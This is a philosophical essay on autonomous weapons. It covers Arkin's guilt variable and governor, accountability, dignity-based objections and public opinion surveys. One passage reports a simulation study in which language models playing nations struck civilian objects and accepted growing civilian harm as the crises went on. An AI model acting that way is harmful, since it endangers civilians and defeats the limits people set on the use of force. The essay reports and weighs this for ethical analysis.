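In one simulation, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm, but kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The two deaths count for 2 points, the failure to predict them for 50, and the unexpected damage to the building for 25. Leaving θ aside, multiplying the total of 77 by 0.75 gives about 58, which is below the limit of 100. Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily to show that the mechanism worked.

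Sharkey compares Arkin's guilt rule to a thermostat. He imagines a care home owner who saves money by turning down the heating until the residents get hypothermia. A court makes the owner install a thermostat locked at a safe temperature. The thermostat protects the residents, but nobody would call it ethical, because the people who had it installed made the moral decision. Arkin's rule likewise disables weapons when a number gets too high, and Sharkey thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name than "guilt". He worries that lawmakers who read about robots with guilt and compassion will believe the machines can reason morally.

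In a footnote, Arkin and colleagues deny that the robot feels anything and say the word refers only to the variable. That answers the charge that they were confused, but in the same article they argue that a robot that strictly obeys the law of war "does indeed exhibit compassion". Sharkey says he might as well call his refrigerator compassionate for never keeping food from his children.

The way the robot calculates guilt also supports Sharkey's argument. A person feels guilty about the harm done, but the robot's own checks mostly measure how wrong its forecast was. If it killed the people in the taxi exactly as predicted, its guilt total would not change unless a human complained. The mechanism is still useful, because a weapon that shuts down after unexpected civilian deaths is safer than one that carries on.

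### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Sharkey thinks it would be hard to say who is accountable if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The robot cannot be held accountable, and although the commander sent it, the fault may lie with the programmer, the manufacturer, the officials who decided to deploy it, or someone who tampered with it. Sharkey considers it immoral to use a weapon without a clear chain of accountability, and expects more civilians to die if nobody fears punishment.

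Sparrow made the argument earlier and in a stronger form. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan report in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that he considers the use of fully autonomous robots unethical, because someone must be responsible for a possible war crime and it would be unjust to blame the commander for what such a robot does. Asaro adds that these weapons could shield commanders from prosecution, because criminal responsibility normally requires a guilty mind.

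Arkin proposes a "responsibility advisor", a program that the operator must go through before a mission. It checks the operator's identity and date of training. It then shows each obligation to fire that the robot will have, one at a time, with news reports of relevant past cases, and the operator must accept each obligation. It does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

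The design also lets one person stop the robot from firing at any time. Making it fire against the governor's ruling takes two people. They must first read which laws they may be breaking, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option to make the robot fire against a ruling.

These records would help investigators when an operator knowingly sends a robot on an unlawful mission, or when two officers override a correct refusal. They would help much less in Sparrow's case, in which everyone followed the procedure and the robot still killed the wrong people. Signing to accept the blame does not give a person any more control over what the robot does. Arkin and colleagues tested only whether the program displayed the right rules to an experimenter playing a new user, and had not yet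 found out whether it made operators behave more lawfully.

An online survey by Arkin's group suggests that people could shift some blame to the machine. Arkin (2009) reports in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that 40% of respondents held an autonomous robot responsible for its own lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent. Respondents blamed robots less than any of the people involved, but no court can punish a robot for its share of the blame.

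Arkin also points out that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, and that few people call them unethical on the grounds that no one can be blamed for what they do. This reply is reasonable when the weapon's behaviour is predictable, since whoever switches on Phalanx knows roughly what it will shoot at. Assigning blame gets harder when a weapon might do a wider range of things.

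### What AI has changed since 2012

In 2012 Sharkey wrote that a robot's sensors could tell that something was human but not much else. He thought limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might come within fifty years. It came much sooner, and vision models can now pick out soldiers, weapons, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"*.

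Sharkey also suspected that human-level common sense might be beyond computers, though he allowed that some unforeseen event could change his mind. Advances in AI have made this doubt largely obsolete too. Current language models reason well about everyday situations. Given a written account of an attack, they can identify the legal issues, apply tests such as the ICRC's and argue either side. Asaro's claim that no known computer system could draw on conflicting legal perspectives is out of date for the same reason.

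These abilities do not yet add up to a robot that can apply the law in battle. A written account already states most of what the robot would have to find out, such as who the farmer was shooting at and why. To recognize surrender, a vision model could spot raised hands or a white cloth, but the legal test is whether the person has clearly shown an intention to give up and has stopped fighting. A man may raise his hands while the comrade beside him keeps shooting, or may be too badly wounded to raise them. The robot might have to work this out from above, through smoke, in a few seconds, while some enemies try to fool it.

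A model that can explain the law may still fail to follow it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models playing nations in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. The average score for expected harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

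Newer models have replaced these three, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models were also planning campaigns rather than recognising targets through a drone's camera, and Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Still, the rise in accepted harm matters for Arkin's argument, because he expected machines to be free of the pressures that make soldiers behave worse as a fight goes on. These models got worse without any fear or anger.

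Arkin's governor could have helped here. Drinkall's models chose from a fixed catalogue of actions, so a simple list of prohibitions could have blocked every strike on a civilian object. An army could use a modern AI model to interpret the scene and a governor to enforce fixed limits. On a battlefield, though, targets don't come with labels, so the governor would have to rely on the labels the model assigns.

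That would also weaken Arkin's answer on accountability. He wanted the ethical parts of the robot to use explicit rules that an operator could read and accept one by one, and he advised against machine learning that produces no readable rules. Modern perception and language models are built with that kind of learning. The operator could still read the rule against attacking civilians, but couldn't read how the model decides who is a civilian.

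## Does being killed on a machine's decision violate human dignity?

Even if engineers overcame all these difficulties and built a robot that told rebels from farmers better than any soldier could, many campaigners would still want to ban it, because the dignity argument does not depend on accuracy. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, suggests that opponents turned to this argument partly because they began to expect that robots would one day comply with the law.

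People use "dignity" for at least three arguments, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. Asaro's argument is about who has the authority to kill. Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that the machine treats its target as an object. Sparrow thinks soldiers owe even their enemies a form of respect, which an army fails to show when it sends a robot to kill them.

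### A decision that only a person may make

Asaro's argument has four premises:

1. Killing someone in war is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary. Somebody must therefore consider, for each use of force, whether it is lawful and worth the lives it may cost.
2. Only a human being can do this. It takes reason, judgement and compassion, and the lives and military aims involved have no fixed values that a machine could look up.
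3. People who hold the authority to kill may pass it only to someone who can answer for using it, and must then supervise that person.
4. A machine cannot answer for anything.

He concludes that nobody may hand this authority to a machine, even one that measurably outperforms people. The third premise describes how armies already work, since every layer of command, from the commander-in-chief to the private, includes a responsible human.

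The first premise seems too broad. Gunners who shell a trench have not considered each soldier in it, yet the law allows them to fire. Asaro can reply that he asks for a considered decision about each use of force, not necessarily about each soldier. The officer who ordered the shelling decided to attack that trench at that time, knowing roughly who was there.

For Asaro, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has decided only to launch it, and the machine decides whom to attack. That is convincing when a drone searches a district for hours, because some of the people it finds may not have been there at launch. It is much less convincing when the commander sends the weapon against a column of tanks in open desert for ten minutes, because he may know as much about what it will hit as an artillery officer knows about what his shells will hit. The argument therefore supports strict limits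 on area and time better than it supports a complete ban.

Asaro accepts the comparison with landmines, which he calls precursors of autonomous weapons, and cites the landmine treaty as a success. But he points out that earlier treaties banned weapons for their effects or because they were indiscriminate. The treaty he proposes would be new because it would ban a way of making the decision to kill.

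Zając objects to the word "arbitrary". He argues that a process that reliably reaches the decisions an expert in the law of war would reach must be responding to the right facts, so he thinks Asaro's real worry is that machines would break the law. Asaro's comparison with the courts offers an answer, since a defendant is owed a hearing even if the verdict would be correct without one. But the comparison is weaker in war, because a human sniper doesn't give an enemy soldier a hearing either.

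That leaves the attacker's own duty to think about the life he is about to take. Asaro finds this duty in the law of war, which is written throughout for human fighters and appeals to their humanity. But its drafters had no other fighters to write for, so this wording does not show that they meant to exclude machines.

Soldiers often neglect this duty. A frightened nineteen-year-old who fires at movement in a window considers very little. Asaro answers that the allowances we make for people under pressure should not become the standard. This is a fair point about ideals, but the frightened soldier still gives the person behind the window no more consideration than a robot would.

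### Treating a person as an object

Immanuel Kant held that human beings have dignity, a worth beyond any price, because they can recognise moral principles and act on them. It is therefore wrong to treat a person merely as a thing. Heyns thought autonomous weapons did this. He called it "death by algorithm", in which the target is like a pest to get rid of and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn likewise wrote that programming a robot to kill a human being treats a rational being as a mere object. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch added that a machine cannot understand what is lost when someone dies. Her objection must be that nobody who understands this loss chose the target, since a bullet cannot understand it either.

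Pop (2018), a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, asks in *Autonomous weapons systems*, a post on the ICRC's blog, what "dignity" would have to mean for these claims to be true. If it means the worth people have because they can direct their own lives, then any weapon that kills them violates it, including a rifle. If it means high rank, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but so would dying of a virus. Pop recommends dropping the word from the debate until people agree on its meaning. A defender of the dignity argument could answer that dying of a virus is no insult because nobody sent the virus, whereas a commander chose to send the robot. That is a good answer, but it implies that the commander commits the wrong, and that the machine's lack of understanding matters only because the commander chose to rely on it.

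The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher also thinks that campaigners use the word "dignity" too broadly. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises his view that dignity belongs to individuals, not to the human species, and protects a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means. He accepts that autonomous weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate those rights, but argues that remotely controlled drones could too. He leaves soldiers out of this argument because they take an active part in the war. Zając thinks this is a mistake, since the law protects soldiers too, for example from treachery and needless suffering.

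Saxton, whom Amanda Sharkey discusses, argues that war generally compromises dignity by sacrificing people to military aims, so a weapon does not violate dignity merely by being autonomous. But he worries that autonomous weapons could increase the moral distance between soldiers and their targets, and he wants people to keep enough control to remain responsible.

Zając replies to Heyns that soldiers shoot an enemy because he is a threat, without denying that he has value. A robot that obeyed the law would stop attacking as soon as the enemy surrendered or was too badly wounded to fight, which is not how people treat pests. Zając also answers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who compare the robot to a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but never for moral reasons. They think it would be wrong to send such a man into combat, though other considerations could outweigh the wrong. Zając suspects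 that we object to the sociopath because we expect him to break the rules eventually. He adds that soldiers' right to decent treatment doesn't extend to what their attackers think of them.

The one argument Zając cannot reduce to something else concerns mercy, the choice to spare an enemy whom the law allows one to kill. In the American Civil War, General Grant held back his artillery from Confederate troops fleeing Richmond across a bridge. He said he "had not the heart" to fire and hoped to capture them soon. His men then had to fight them for another week. Zając concludes that mercy usually shifts the risk onto one's own comrades, and that it makes most sense toward child soldiers and people forced to fight. He would handle those cases through the robot's rules of engagement.

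This seems too quick. If robots do the fighting, sparing an enemy puts fewer comrades in danger, so mercy should carry less risk than it did for Grant. Rules written in advance can also fail to cover a case that calls for mercy. Zając himself cites a small unit that found a six-year-old acting as a lookout for the Taliban and refused to consider shooting the child, even though this put the unit at risk. A programmer could write a rule for children but might not think of the next case where mercy is called for. Still, the mercy argument supports a ban less than it supports keeping soldiers near the robots in such places, which Zając expects armies to do anyway.

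Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist (not Noel Sharkey), supports a ban and agrees that autonomous weapons offend against dignity. But she thinks other weapons do too, and that the meaning of "dignity" varies too much between cultures and periods for a ban to rest on it alone. When AI researchers threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST, its president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity". She points out that it is unclear what else this promise rules out. She advises campaigners to add arguments about the law and global stability. She is most convinced by the argument Noel Sharkey relies on, that machines lack the understanding needed to apply the law of war.

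### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes more to Arkin than most opponents do. He accepts that robots might tell lawful from unlawful targets very reliably in some settings, such as combat against submarines or tanks, and looks for a reason why using them would still be wrong.

He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, we must do to them as persons. On this view, a soldier who asks whether someone is a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked, but if a robot decides, nobody gives the person it kills that acknowledgment.

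Sparrow himself raises the main objection, which is that a robot may be only a tool unless it is a moral agent. The relationship of respect would then hold between the officer who launches the robot and the people it kills. That officer does not know who those people will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away. If the officer who fires the missile can respect the people he kills, it is hard to see why the officer who launches a robot cannot.

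So Sparrow falls back on the argument that the choice of weapon can express disrespect. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt. The duty to respect the dead does not depend on custom, though what counts as mutilation partly does. Sparrow thinks that most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and that this is enough to justify a ban. He admits that the case is weaker than many critics of these weapons would like, because customs change and a generation used to robot guards and robot ambulances might not see it as an insult.

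### One death or three

Suppose an army wants to destroy a command post in a village of 300 civilians. Planners expect a human-led strike to kill three villagers and an autonomous strike to kill one. Either strike would be lawful and would kill the nine soldiers inside the post. Assume the forecasts are reliable and there is no time for the arrangement Asaro would prefer, in which the machine advises a human.

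If dignity is an absolute limit, the army may not use the robot. It must either send people, who would kill two more villagers, or call off the attack. Absolutists often say that we must not do wrong even to prevent others from doing worse. That principle does not help much here, because the same army does the killing in both strikes. Absolutists can consistently reject both strikes, but other people may then suffer because the command post is left intact. The limit would also hold if people would kill 300 villagers and the robot 100.

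If dignity is one weight among others, the answer depends on how heavy it is and how it adds up. Say that being killed on a machine's decision adds a wrong equal to a fraction d of a civilian death, for each person killed. Leave out the soldiers' deaths, which are the same in both strikes. The human-led strike then costs 3, and the autonomous strike costs 1 + 10d, because it kills ten people in all. The robot is better if

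1 + 10d < 3, or d < 0.2.

With 99 soldiers in the post, d would have to be below 0.02. It seems odd that the case against the robot should get stronger as the number of lawful targets rises. Someone who counts the wrong once per attack avoids this result and would choose the robot unless that wrong is worse than two deaths.

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) ranks the claims instead of adding them up. An act in a just war meets his basic standard if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimises incidental harm to them. A robot meets the standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would.

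Kahn grants for the sake of argument that using a robot shows contempt for enemy soldiers. He considers this a lesser offence against dignity than failing to protect civilians, and thinks that avoiding the graver offence nearly always comes first. In one of his cases, an officer who must capture a position to prevent atrocities can send either a disciplined company or a robot that is even better at sparing civilians. Kahn thinks dignity requires the officer to use the robot. He admits that he asserts the ranking "rather dogmatically". His standard also leaves out the human decision that Asaro considers essential, so anyone who accepts Asaro's premises will say that Kahn has assumed the point at issue.

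The villagers themselves also have reason to favour the robot. If the risk is spread evenly, each villager faces, before the attack, a 1 in 100 chance of dying in the human-led strike and a 1 in 300 chance in the autonomous one. Most would presumably choose the lower risk. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's similar claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the attacker created both dangers. He is right that this consent cannot justify the attack. But if the attack will happen anyway, the villagers' preference is still a good reason to choose the less deadly strike.

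But the villagers cannot waive a claim that belongs to the nine soldiers, and Heyns held that dignity in the use of force mainly protects the people targeted. The strongest argument for Arkin's side is that the soldiers die in either strike. Rejecting the robot for their sake asks a great deal of villagers who never took up arms, because two more of them would die so that a person, perhaps after a few seconds' thought, decides to kill the soldiers.

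Asaro's side is strongest when the question is which rule to adopt rather than which strike to order. People making a treaty don't know that a robot will kill one civilian where soldiers would kill three. Once states accept that better performance gives a machine authority to kill, they have no obvious reason to limit that authority to attacks on command posts, and Asaro worries about police and border guards as well. A right that can be overridden whenever the forecasts are favourable protects very little, since the people who want to use the weapon usually make the forecasts. He also holds that a society chooses what kind of world it wants to live in when it chooses its weapons.

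This is a serious reason for a strict rule, but much of its force comes from the danger of error and abuse. If the forecasts in the village are reliable and there is no third option, the case for the robot looks stronger.

### What the public thinks

Polls matter to this argument because Sparrow relies on public revulsion. In December 2020, 62% of people questioned in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons, 21% supported them and 17% were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll.

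Public support for autonomous weapons varies with how a survey describes them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that in a 2015 American experiment, support was 41% when the weapons were for attack and no more effective than the alternatives, but 61% when they protected American soldiers and worked better. Michael Horowitz had presented such an experiment as evidence that opposition depends on context. Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found most Americans opposed, disputed his method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). According to Horowitz's reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), she called it "biased in favor of killer robots". He argued that a plain question mixes people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons.

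The most recent large survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers military AI more broadly. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

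That last use was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People who believed on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions rated it lower, but believing that AI benefits society predicted support for this use about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted resistance. The question described a defensive weapon and gave no information about its accuracy, so the answers don't show whether people would accept more deaths to keep a human in charge.

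Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka came closer to testing this in an American survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*. Respondents disliked autonomous weapons at first but came to favour them when told that the weapons were less likely than human-operated systems to misidentify targets. Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* reports that mentioning that automated killing might be undignified had little effect. The team and a fourth researcher then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of error, according to the center's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026).

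Public opinion cannot show whether killing by machine is wrong. Majorities once accepted slavery, and most respondents will never be the target of such a weapon. The swing towards accurate machines does suggest that few respondents treat dignity as an absolute limit, though they may still value it and think that lives outweigh it.

Public opinion has more bearing on the law, because the Martens clause refers to "the dictates of public conscience", although its drafters may not have meant quick answers to a pollster. Opinion also bears directly on Sparrow's argument, because if what a weapon expresses depends on shared attitudes, evidence about those attitudes can support or weaken his case. The experiments suggest that much of the hostility he cites is fear of mistakes. Asaro's and Heyns's arguments do not depend on public opinion.
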